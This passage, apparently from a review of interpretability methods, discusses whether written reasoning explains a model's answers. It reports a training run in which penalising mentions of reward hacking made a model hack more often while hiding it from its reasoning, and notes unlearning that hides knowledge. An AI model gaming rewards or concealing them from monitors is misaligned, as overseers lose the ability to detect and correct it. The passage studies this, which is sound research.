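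How much this matters depends on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The developers could measure a fall in test scores, but to conclude that the knowledge was gone was to make a claim about the mechanism.

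### Written reasoning as a causal claim

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer without any analysis of activations. A reader who accepts this explanation makes the causal assumption that the written steps are mediators, so different steps would have led to a different answer. The reader also assumes that nothing important influenced the answer through a path the text omits.

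Google has published evidence against the second assumption. As Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, one training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here, also called a reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

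| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the model's written reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by 10%, or by much more if they counted the related terms, when it had risen by about a quarter.

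In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it comes from one pair of runs. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures also suggest that a shortcut stated in the reasoning was useful evidence, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end of training. When the model mentioned no shortcut, that was weaker evidence that it had not used one, even at the start, when it left out one hack in nine. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving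 problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models and towards detecting misbehaviour from their activations.

A researcher can test whether a written reasoning step affects a model's answer by editing the step and letting the model continue. This is the text equivalent of activation patching. If the answer changes, the step can affect it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, or it may have recomputed the original step without writing it down, much as other components can take over when an experimenter disables one.
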